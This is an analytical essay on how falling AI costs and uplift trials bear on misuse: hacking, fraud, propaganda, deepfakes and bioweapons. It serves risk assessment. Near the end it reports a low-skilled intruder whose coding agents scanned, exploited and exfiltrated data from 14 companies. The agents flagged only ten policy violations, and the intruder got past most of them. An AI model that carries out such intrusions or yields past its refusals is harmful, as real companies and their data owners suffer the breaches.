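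The human figure appears to be a market price, while the AI figure covers only tokens. At an assumed $100 an hour, $100,000 buys 1,000 hours, or half a working year. A price that high presumably also reflects searches that found nothing and the scarcity of people who can do the work. The agents had clear targets in a controlled setting. In more realistic conditions they did worse and their costs doubled, which cuts the ratio to 1,000 even before counting the extra failures. Both companies work in security, so they benefit when attacks look alarmingly cheap.

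Carlini and colleagues write that turning a published flaw into an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. At $100 an hour, two days to three weeks of work would cost $1,600 to $12,000. Mythos Preview's two Linux exploits cost up to $1,000 and $2,000, so the model could have cut the cost about tenfold or hardly at all. It might not have been cheaper than a criminal programmer who earns $20 an hour, but it would still have been faster.

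### Bigger bills and cheaper tasks

The highest published cost is for an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that was not yet in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK for about $100,000 in usage costs. The table lists this with the other measurements. In the figures from Zhang and colleagues, an attempt means up to three tries at one flaw.

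| Date | Task | Model | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Exploit a flaw from a report (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | $0.14 | $0.25 | Finding the flaw |
| May 2025 | Find a flaw in software known to have one (Zhang and colleagues) | o3 in Codex | $3 | $25 | Attempts on software with no flaw to find |
| October 2025 | Find and exploit a flaw in a smart contract (Xiao and colleagues) | GPT-5 | $1.22 | $1,738 | Building the agent and the filters |
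| January 2026 | Solve a hacking challenge (Wiz and Irregular, in Goldman) | Not named | Not given | Under $50 | Finding targets; realistic conditions |
| April 2026 | Find a serious flaw in OpenBSD (Carlini and colleagues) | Mythos Preview | Under $20 | Under $20,000 | Staff time; value of the other findings |
| April 2026 | Exploit a known Linux flaw (Carlini and colleagues) | Mythos Preview | Not given | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 | Failed attempts on other flaws |
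| July 2026 | Find a weakness in HAWK (Anthropic) | Mythos Preview | Not given | About $100,000 | The researcher's time |
| October 2026 | Break into an online shop (Claims Journal) | DeepSeek and Claude Code | $4 | $50 | Operator's time, servers, cash-out, risk of arrest |

The largest bills for AI hacking have risen sharply, but they were for completely different tasks, so they don't show that hacking has become more expensive. Codex's whole search for flaws in May 2025 cost $123, and the HAWK attack 14 months later cost about 800 times as much. The models of 2025 probably couldn't have found the HAWK weakness at any price.

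Bills for the hardest tasks can rise because models are improving. A large budget makes sense only if a model can keep making progress for days instead of getting stuck after an hour, which fits AISI's finding that success rates keep rising as the token limit doubles. An index that averaged the costs reported in headlines could therefore rise even as attacks got easier. The biggest bills are still useful as a record of what a large budget can now achieve.

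To see whether a capability is getting cheaper, researchers have to keep the task the same and change the model. Carlini and colleagues did this with flaws in the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. The cost per success therefore fell, unless each attempt with Mythos Preview cost about 90 times as much. The exploits worked against a test version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's protections, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the change than of the cost of attacking somebody's computer.

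Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens used in a successful smart contract exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, so the same number of tokens would produce about 3.4 times as many successful runs. A second calculation on the same page gives a fall of 65.8% in just under six months. Both figures exclude failed runs. Newer models failed less often, so the number of tokens per success probably fell even faster when failed runs are included.

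Prices per token have also fallen. In April 2026, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, once the free credits ran out. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest model of the same class cost $8 and $40, a drop of 68% in seven months. If the OpenBSD search used the same number of tokens at the new prices, it would cost at most $6,400 instead of $20,000.

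The newer model is also better at hacking. It scored 76.3% on one cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for the previous version, and Anthropic describes the earlier updates as improvements on Mythos Preview too. But Anthropic generally reports scores at the highest effort setting, where models tend to use more tokens. If the new model used three times as many tokens per attempt, the lower price would save almost nothing, though a higher success rate could still reduce the cost per success.

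The 70% fall in token use and the 68% fall in price can't be combined to show how much cheaper a real attack has become, because the token counts come from smart contracts and models released in 2025, while the prices are for a different class of model in 2026. Multiplying the two would make a successful exploit about ten times cheaper.

Most criminals also can't buy at these prices, because Anthropic sells Mythos models only to organisations it has vetted. The relevant price for a criminal is that of the best model they can get. The NorForge hacker used tools that were already on general sale or free to download, and they worked on about one shop in twelve.

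If the price of Mythos-class tokens kept falling at the same rate, a search that cost $100,000 in July 2026 would cost about $5,000 around the start of 2028. The NorForge hacker's entire token budget for three weeks was about that much. The projection is based on two price lists from one company and assumes that newer models would need as many tokens for the same search. If they need fewer, as they did with smart contracts, the cost would reach $5,000 sooner.

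## For which harms is cost informative?

When the price of a search falls from $100,000 to $5,000, more people can afford it, but they will do more harm only if the price was holding them back. Money and labour have long limited fraud, and editing skill used to limit sexual deepfakes. Cost probably matters less to state propagandists, and it doesn't seem to be the main reason biological attacks are so rare.

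### Phishing and phone scams

A phishing message tricks its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person, which works better but takes much longer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could do the tailoring. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who thought they would receive targeted marketing, and randomly split them into four groups. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% in the group sent emails written by human experts. An AI tool that researched each person online and wrote the emails by itself also got 54% to click, and letting a person correct its work raised this only to 56%.

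With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be from a third to almost three quarters. The difference in labour was much clearer. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per target to do the tool's job by hand, while the tool did it for roughly four cents.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether such emails would be profitable. They valued a successful fraud at $136 and assumed, in their middle case, that 2.35% of clicks end in one, a typical conversion rate in legitimate marketing. They allowed half an hour for each expert email and one minute for each AI email. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, each successful fraud would have to bring in about $215 to break even with expert emails, but only $11 with AI ones. At the assumed $136, a criminal would therefore lose money by writing the emails by hand and make money by using AI.

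But the experts in the experiment wrote a single email, about research jobs in many disciplines, and sent it to their whole group, so they didn't spend half an hour on each person. Half an hour spread over 25 people is 72 seconds each, close to the minute allowed for an AI email. AI therefore has a large cost advantage only when the targets have too little in common for one email to suit them all.

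A criminal would also have to build the tool. The team estimated that this would take 260 hours, or $16,120 at an engineer's wage. In the middle case, the criminal would recover that money after about 10,200 emails. The number rises to about 54,000 if 0.6% of clicks lead to money and falls to about 2,900 if 7.9% do. The team found no credible estimate of the real rate for fraud. It also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so it probably overestimated the profits.

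Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, built agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could talk to a victim by phone while operating a website. They tried five scams five times each, and nine of the 25 attempts worked. A successful scam cost less than $0.75 on average, not counting the cost of failed attempts. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success was about $1.80.

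A researcher played the victim and believed everything the agent said, so the experiment didn't test persuasion. Real scammers also have to pay for calls to people who hang up. If one person in 1,000 believes the caller and each failed call costs a cent, finding a believer costs about $10, several times the cost of the scam itself.

### Competing with forced labour

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, did test persuasion, in the context of romance-baiting. In this scam, the scammer spends weeks befriending or courting someone online and then talks them into a fake investment. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with a human and an AI agent, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human persuaded 18%.

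That gap probably overstates AI's advantage over real scammers. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. Even so, the gap suggests that AI can do the job well enough to replace some of the people who do it now.

The team also interviewed 145 people from inside the scam business, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early, scripted work of finding victims and winning their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

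Labour clearly limited these gangs, since they trafficked people to get it. But an estimate based on ordinary wages would have predicted automation too early. Suppose a captive worker costs a gang $10 a day and keeps 30 conversations going, so each conversation costs about 33 cents a day. An AI agent that costs 50 cents per conversation would be cheaper than an employee who earns $100 a day, or $3.33 per conversation, but not cheaper than the captive worker. A fall from 50 cents to 40 would give the gang no reason to switch, while a fall from 40 to 30 could lead it to automate. Token prices have dropped a great deal since these interviews, so AI may already be cheaper than captive labour for some gangs.

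Even if AI made conversation with victims cheap, the gang would still be limited by its number of senior specialists. Junior staff hand victims over to these specialists when they are ready to invest, and insiders considered this stage too important to leave to a machine. If AI increased the number of trusting victims tenfold, the gang would need more specialists or have to drop the less promising victims.

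### What fraudsters earn

Americans reported losing $893 million in 2025 to crimes that involved AI, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was about 4% of all losses in the report. The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

Victims can mention AI only if they notice it, and the FBI said its totals might be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million total, while scams in which the caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

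The complaints also miss many small frauds. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), based on a survey of more than 5,100 adults, put total losses at more than three times the FBI's figure. In 56% of the scams people described to Gallup, the victim lost $500 or less, whereas the average loss in the FBI's complaints was over $20,000. Cheaper attacks should mostly add small targets that weren't worth the effort before, so the FBI's figures may miss much of the resulting growth in fraud.

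Cryptocurrency leaves a public record of payments, so researchers can estimate what scammers earn without asking victims. Chainalysis, which traces these payments, found that scams with links to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. It identified the AI-linked scams from payments that known scammers had made for AI tools, according to Investment Executive. Rich gangs can afford more tools, so their use of AI may be a result of their success as well as a cause.

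It matters whether revenue grows through more payments or larger ones. According to text from the company's report in Asia Times, crypto scam revenue was $12 billion in 2024 and at least $14 billion in 2025, while the average payment rose from $782 to $2,764. If both averages cover all the payments, the number of payments fell by about two thirds, and the whole increase in revenue came from larger ones. A lower cost per attempt can't by itself explain larger payments. AI may have helped scammers persuade people to send more, or scammers may have chosen richer victims.

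### Propaganda

AI can save a lot of the labour that goes into writing propaganda. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, considered a propagandist who has a language model draft short social media posts and pays people to check them. This is cheaper than paying people to write the posts if

*(cost of checking a draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable < cost of writing a post by hand*

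Musser's figures for wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and output (5 to 25 posts an hour) come from reports about Russian propaganda operations. He assumed that people can check drafts two to ten times as fast as they can write posts, and that each draft costs 0.06 to 2.4 cents to generate.

For example, with values near the middle of these ranges, a writer who earns $6 an hour and produces 15 posts an hour costs 40 cents per post. If the same person can check 90 drafts an hour, checking costs 6.7 cents per draft, and generating each draft adds a cent. If three quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 10 cents. Over ten million posts, the propagandist saves about $3 million compared with having the person write them.

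Because the inputs were uncertain, Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. On average, AI became cheaper once a quarter of its drafts were usable, though the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 51%. With three quarters usable, the average saving over ten million posts was about $3 million, ranging from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser thought that most campaigns would need people to check the drafts. If drafts from today's models no longer need checking, the cost of writing falls to about a cent per post.

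But running a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing for it, as Musser acknowledges. Suppose an account costs $1 and makes ten posts before the platform removes it. This adds 10 cents to every post, so AI cuts the total cost per post from 50 cents to 20. Even if the writing were free, a post would still cost 10 cents. The University of Cambridge team found that the price of Telegram and WhatsApp verifications rose before elections, which fits the idea that accounts are a scarce part of the operation.

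Readers' attention is scarce too. Suppose the cost per post falls by 60%, and the propagandist publishes ten times as many posts but reaches only twice as many readers. Spending rises fourfold and the cost per reader doubles, which someone tracking only the cost per post would miss.

States could afford large campaigns before AI could write them. Musser estimated, from data that Twitter released on accounts it had removed between 2018 and 2021, that actors linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and actors linked to Turkey 15 million. Even at his average of 44 cents for a post written by hand, 15 million posts would cost only $6.6 million. Much of the Saudi activity cost less than that because software was posting verses from the Quran.

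A small political group may be able to afford a campaign of 100,000 posts for the first time if the price falls from $40,000 to $10,000. The cost of writing is therefore a better guide to how many small groups will try propaganda than to what governments will do.

AI might also lower the cost of distribution indirectly. Investigators often recognise fake accounts by their repeated text or by mistakes a native speaker wouldn't make, and language models can avoid both. If better writing lets the $1 account last for 50 posts instead of ten, its cost per post falls from 10 cents to two. A useful cost figure for propaganda would therefore have to include the price of accounts and reflect how long they last.

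Propagandists may also be slow to adopt tools that save them money. In the 2010s, some analysts expected Russia to release a wave of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Musser noted in 2023 that deepfakes had remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. It is very hard to tell whether a campaign has changed anyone's mind, so a government propaganda office may be under little pressure to become more efficient.

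### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Making a convincing one used to take time and considerable editing skill. An app can now make one from an ordinary photo, at almost no cost to the user. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey study, cites news reports that people had used apps such as Telegram to generate fake nude images of more than 680,000 women.

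It also cites a 2022 survey by Flynn and colleagues, in which 14.1% of respondents had experienced some form of abuse involving deepfakes or digitally altered images. For 11.3%, someone had created such an image without their consent. These figures include images altered by hand, and the survey appeared before AI image generators were widely used, so the figures are better evidence of how common this abuse already was than of how much AI has added.

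*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found that men were more likely than women to report that someone had made such an image of them. Rates were also higher among younger people, people with disabilities and sexual minorities. In the news reports about apps, by contrast, the victims were women. One possible reason for the difference is that people can report only the images they know about. Someone whose classmate makes a fake image and never shares it will answer no, so surveys of victims probably undercount the cheapest and most private uses.

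A fall in the cost of making abusive fake images of people is likely to increase this harm quickly. The person who makes the image often has a particular victim in mind, sees at once whether the app has worked, and doesn't need to persuade anyone, sell anything or launder money. The victim can't block the attempt. Many people who would never have spent ten hours editing a photo might spend a minute using an app.

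Once the cost reaches zero, however, tracking it can't provide any further warning. The number of images then depends more on how easily people can find the apps and whether they expect punishment. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines the online forums that help sustain the making of these images. Closing such a forum could reduce the number of images without changing the cost of making one.

Reported financial losses don't measure this harm well either. In 2025, people under 20 sent the FBI 11,316 reports of sextortion, which means threatening to publish sexual images of someone. The losses averaged only about $115, and the FBI doesn't say how many of the images were fake.

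### Biological weapons

Some costs of working with DNA have fallen greatly, and reading a human genome is now more than ten million times cheaper. The first cost €2.5 billion to read, and one now costs €100 to €200, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*.

The price of synthesis, or making DNA to order, has fallen much less over the past decade. *On DNA and Transistors* gives one large supplier's 2014 price as $0.34 per base pair, the unit of DNA length. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) lists that supplier's advertised price in August 2026 as $0.15, and the median of four suppliers as $0.11. Rob Carlson, who has charted these prices for more than 20 years, suspected that the 2014 figure counted both strands of the DNA, which would make the fall even smaller. He also warned on synthesis.cc (2022) that companies have often sold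 synthetic DNA below cost, so the price isn't a reliable measure of what it costs to make.

Biological attacks have not increased to match. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, examines one of only two known non-state attempts to make and spread a biological weapon of this type. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult active in Japan in the 1990s, made the attempt. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh puts the cult's net worth at about $1.5 billion in March 1995 and its peak membership at 20,000 to 40,000, including scientists and engineers.

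Aum still failed to make a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes this as a sign that such weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed. The cult did succeed with a chemical weapon, which killed 12 people on the Tokyo subway.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a long study of the cult, explained the difference by saying that a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas biological work demands a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). People usually get such skill through practice. A group can't buy it as easily as equipment, and a secret group can't advertise for somebody who has it. Trials of AI help in biology could test whether AI can replace some of that practice.

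Biological weapons also lack a working market. A ransomware gang that can't break into a company can buy access from someone who has, and a supplier who delivers will get more orders. But biological weapons have so few would-be customers that suppliers have little chance to specialise, compete or build a reputation. Researchers therefore have no criminal prices to track over time. The price of synthetic DNA is a poor substitute, because nearly all the buyers are doing ordinary research.

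Very few people want to kill at random on this scale, and those who do may not respond to cost as a thief would. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not discourage Aum. A fraudster with the same record would probably have run out of money or switched to another scam, but the cult was rich and wasn't trying to make a profit.

### When cost is a good guide

The four harms differ in ways that affect how much a fall in cost can tell us.

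| Harm | Willing people | Number of attempts | How soon they see results | Main limit before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Many | Thousands | Days to months | Labour |
| Propaganda | Some governments and many small groups | Up to millions of posts | Slowly, if ever | Accounts and attention; labour for small groups |
| Sexual deepfakes | Many | Unlimited | Immediately | Editing skill and time |
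| Biological weapons | Very few | A handful | Slowly | Hands-on skill and lack of intent |

Cost is most informative when money or labour is the binding constraint, the one that stops people from doing more. An AI tool that halves the cost of writing greatly helps a scammer who spends all day writing messages, but hardly helps a propagandist who has run out of accounts to post from. The binding constraint can also change. Once AI has made conversation cheap for a romance-baiting gang, the gang may be short of specialists who can persuade victims to hand over money, in which case further falls in token prices will predict little about how much harm it does.

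Cost is also more informative when many people are willing to commit the act. Some of them will find it almost worthwhile at the current cost, so even a modest fall will lead a few more to act. If only three groups in the world are interested, a tenfold fall may lead none of them to act, or all three.

Repeated attempts make the cost measurable. After thousands of emails, a criminal or a researcher can calculate the cost per success with some confidence, which isn't possible after one or two failed attempts. Quick feedback shortens the delay between a fall in cost and a rise in harm, because criminals can see that a cheaper method works and others can copy it. Without feedback, people may ignore a cheap method that works or keep paying for one that doesn't.

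Rare catastrophes meet almost none of these conditions. Suppose that one person in ten million would use a biological weapon if they could, and that 1,000 people have the necessary skill. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.0001. If AI raises the number of skilled people to a million, the expected number rises to 0.1. The risk is a thousand times higher, but there is still about a 90% chance that nobody has both and so no attack takes place. Researchers who waited for attacks to confirm the danger would probably see none, and the first one could be a catastrophe.

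For harms like this, the average attacker's cost matters much less than whether any one willing person or group can complete every stage. The minimum skill needed to manage the whole task is a better measure than money. Cutting Aum's expenses tenfold would probably have made little difference to a cult worth $1.5 billion, but a tool that gave its members the skill they lacked could have made an enormous difference, even at a price of $100 million.

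## What can uplift studies say about when misuse will spread?

When skill limits a harmful act more than money does, an uplift study is the most direct way to measure how much of that skill AI can replace. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and time limit, and compare the results. If 20% of people finish without AI and 30% finish with it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or 1.5-fold.

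Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a hacking contest, used AI agents, while most of the weaker teams did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in another contest on the same platform, about 73% of the teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The 27-point gap could come from the agents, from stronger teams choosing to use them, or from both. When researchers assign AI at random, the two groups should be about equally skilled, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the AI.

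The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. Most trials give it ordinary internet access, because a would-be attacker already has that. But search engines now answer questions with AI, so researchers have to block those answers to get a comparison group without AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies, and these shifting baselines were among the problems that came up. A 2026 trial that allowed AI search results would probably find less uplift than one that blocked them, even with the same model.

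*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to commit the harmful act, so they use stand-ins such as a written plan, a harmless organism or a practice network. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses this ethical constraint.

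### Turning uplift into a skill cost

One can calculate a skill cost from a trial by dividing the total hours worked, including by people who failed, by the number of successes. In the hacking trial that AISI commissioned, RAND found that AI raised the share of novices who completed the easiest attack by 18 percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share rose from 20% to 38% and that everyone worked for eight hours. A hundred novices in each group would work 800 hours, so each success would take 40 hours without AI and about 21 with it.

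If we price the hours at $25 each, the skill cost per success falls from $1,000 to about $530. This figure is easy to compare with the cost of tokens, but it assumes an attacker can hire a hundred novices and wait to see who succeeds.

Counting only the time that successful people took can misstate how much AI saves, because it leaves out everyone who failed and compares different kinds of people. AI may help some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, and their times raise the average for the AI group. For example, RAND found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI. If that meant 2.5 hours instead of 5.5, counting only successful people would put the saving at three hours, or $75.

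Researchers can also look for the least skilled group that can do the task. Suppose that without AI 60% of experts, 20% of technically trained people and no novices succeed, and that with AI the figures are 70%, 40% and 10%. If an attacker will accept a 10% chance of success, AI lowers the minimum skill from technical training to none. If the attacker needs a 50% chance, the task requires an expert with or without AI.

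These conversions don't make the results more certain. RAND's estimates were generally not statistically significant, so the true saving could be much larger than in these examples, or zero.

### Attack plans on paper

Participants in the early biology trials had to plan an attack. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and experts graded everyone's answers out of ten. Accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

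RAND ran a similar trial with models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable (*p* = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

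Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had a more worrying result, which Gupta and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, put at a 2.53-fold uplift. According to Anthropic, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had only eight to ten people each and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It compared seven AI developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

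A ratio like that can describe different situations. If scores rose from 10% to 25%, both groups wrote hopeless plans, but if they rose from 35% to 89%, the people with AI may have come close to a workable one. With so few participants, one person can also change the ratio a great deal. Suppose nine people without AI score 20% each and nine with AI score 50% each, for a ratio of 2.5. If one of those without AI happened to know the subject and scored 90% instead, the ratio would be 1.8.

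Ho and Berg report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025) that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards and called this a "precautionary and provisional action". That seems a sensible use of a small, alarming trial, because a developer choosing safeguards needs to know whether the model could plausibly give serious help, not when somebody will use it.

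The largest planning trial is Amazon's, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. It had 527 participants with a little relevant education, each assigned to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some planned with AI from the start, some without it, and some without it on the first day before using it to revise their plans on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. Everyone in a given field had the same imaginary budget ($7,500 in three of the four fields), so the trial tested skill while holding money constant.

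Gupta and colleagues set a threshold in advance, which required AI to make a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on some measure of plan quality. Only the radiological plans met it. Poor instructions from the AI don't explain why the other fields fell short, since experts rated 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the field, as containing expert-level instruction. A model can apparently give expert-level instruction without making a novice's plan much better than one written with a search engine.

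In at least one field, AI also had significant effects in opposite directions, depending on whether people used it to write a plan or to revise one. A trial of only one of these uses would have been misleading.

The trial tested an unreleased version of the model. Amazon then retrained the model and added filters, and in a repeat of the trial it no longer crossed the threshold. Testing before release gives about the earliest warning possible, but the published uplift is for a version that no criminal could use. The trial also produced only plans, and the graders had to guess whether they would work.

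### From the screen to the laboratory

Two trials from 2025, both published in February 2026, tested novices with the same generation of models and got very different results. The main difference between the trials was that one took place on a computer and the other in a laboratory.

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the computer-based trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They gave 57 biology novices questions and programming tasks from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

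Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Most of the written answers came from ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI, so the results depend more on those ten than the number of questions might suggest.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves, without human help, techniques that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials. In one group, 77 participants could use the best models from Anthropic,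 Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence of three tasks. Results for the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The most favourable was for growing cells, where 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

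AI seems to have helped people get started. The team divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. But the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices have trouble noticing such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, people with AI lowered their estimate of how much it had helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

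The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is the best evidence so far that models couldn't replace much hands-on skill in 2025, and it fits Danzig's explanation of why Aum Shinrikyo failed with biology. But the two trials had different participants and tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of the value of that skill.

Small laboratory trials can still show how people use AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that such research should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical significance. Those descriptions would help a developer decide what to fix, but they wouldn't provide a number to track from year to year.

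### Hacking trials

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early trial in which Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model helped people hack. All 62 volunteers were Meta employees, and half were experts in attacking systems. Each spent an hour on a practice attack with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with both the search engine and the model. The model provided no significant uplift. But everyone used the model second, so practice could have inflated the measured uplift or tiredness could have reduced it.

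Later trials found that AI helped beginners somewhat. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who stand to gain a lot from code they couldn't write themselves. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, also found a benefit, but it was not statistically significant. Among people who worked both with and without AI, the weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best. Some of that improvement may be luck, because people who happen to do badly once tend to do better the next time.

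RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of its 157 participants had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With AI, novices gained 18 points on the easiest attack, compared with five for technically trained people, and most of the novices' gain came at the beginning. RAND thinks AI gave novices enough basic knowledge, or enough encouragement, to carry on. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-up messages.

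Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, but AI agents solved every challenge in a RAND follow-up for less than $20 in total. RAND used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two models available in April 2026. The researchers gave the agents instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a program froze.

### The novice who breached 14 companies

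In June 2026 the security research group OALABS described a real intruder who used AI in much the same way. He had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, downloaded everything in the intruder's working folder and gave it to OALABS, according to *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026). The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including his instructions and the models' reasoning.

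His instructions were often vague, and Claude did most of the work. It looked for exposed services, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected data. In over 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged only nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, and he got past most of these flags. The logs document break-ins at no fewer than 14 companies.

The case includes several factors in the cost of an attack that a trial leaves out. The attacker targeted real companies and had a motive to keep going. He appears to have paid little or nothing for tokens, because he used a Claude installation stolen from a software developer and had several other stolen ones in storage. He also had to find a way to make money, and he seems to have got stuck there. Claude's reports estimated the dollar value of the stolen data, and he eventually obtained a list of ways to profit from it, but most of the policy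 blocks came at this stage. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* confirms that OALABS found no evidence that he had sold any data or extorted anyone.

He also did a poor job of hiding his identity. He asked Claude to help with his CV, which contained his full name, education and LinkedIn profile, and he later revealed his home internet address. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. AI had greatly reduced the skill he needed to break in, but he still lacked the skill to stay anonymous. No trial would detect this, because volunteers don't need to conceal who they are.

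But the logs can't show what he would have done without AI. He might have managed three of the 14 break-ins with free hacking tools, or none. A trial measures this by giving similar people the same task without AI. The logs also come from one person, whom OALABS found because he made mistakes. If a thousand other novices had tried and given up in the first week, nobody would have written about them, so the case can't provide a success rate.

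This example does give good evidence of the minimum skill needed, because a single case is enough to lower that estimate. There are other cases too. Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected logs that other attackers had left exposed, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using AI to develop attacks and find flaws.

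A trial could easily miss such people. Suppose one novice in 1,000 has the persistence and luck to complete some attack with AI. Active Site's trial had 77 novices in its AI group, so it would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of them. Among a million people willing to try, there would be about 1,000.

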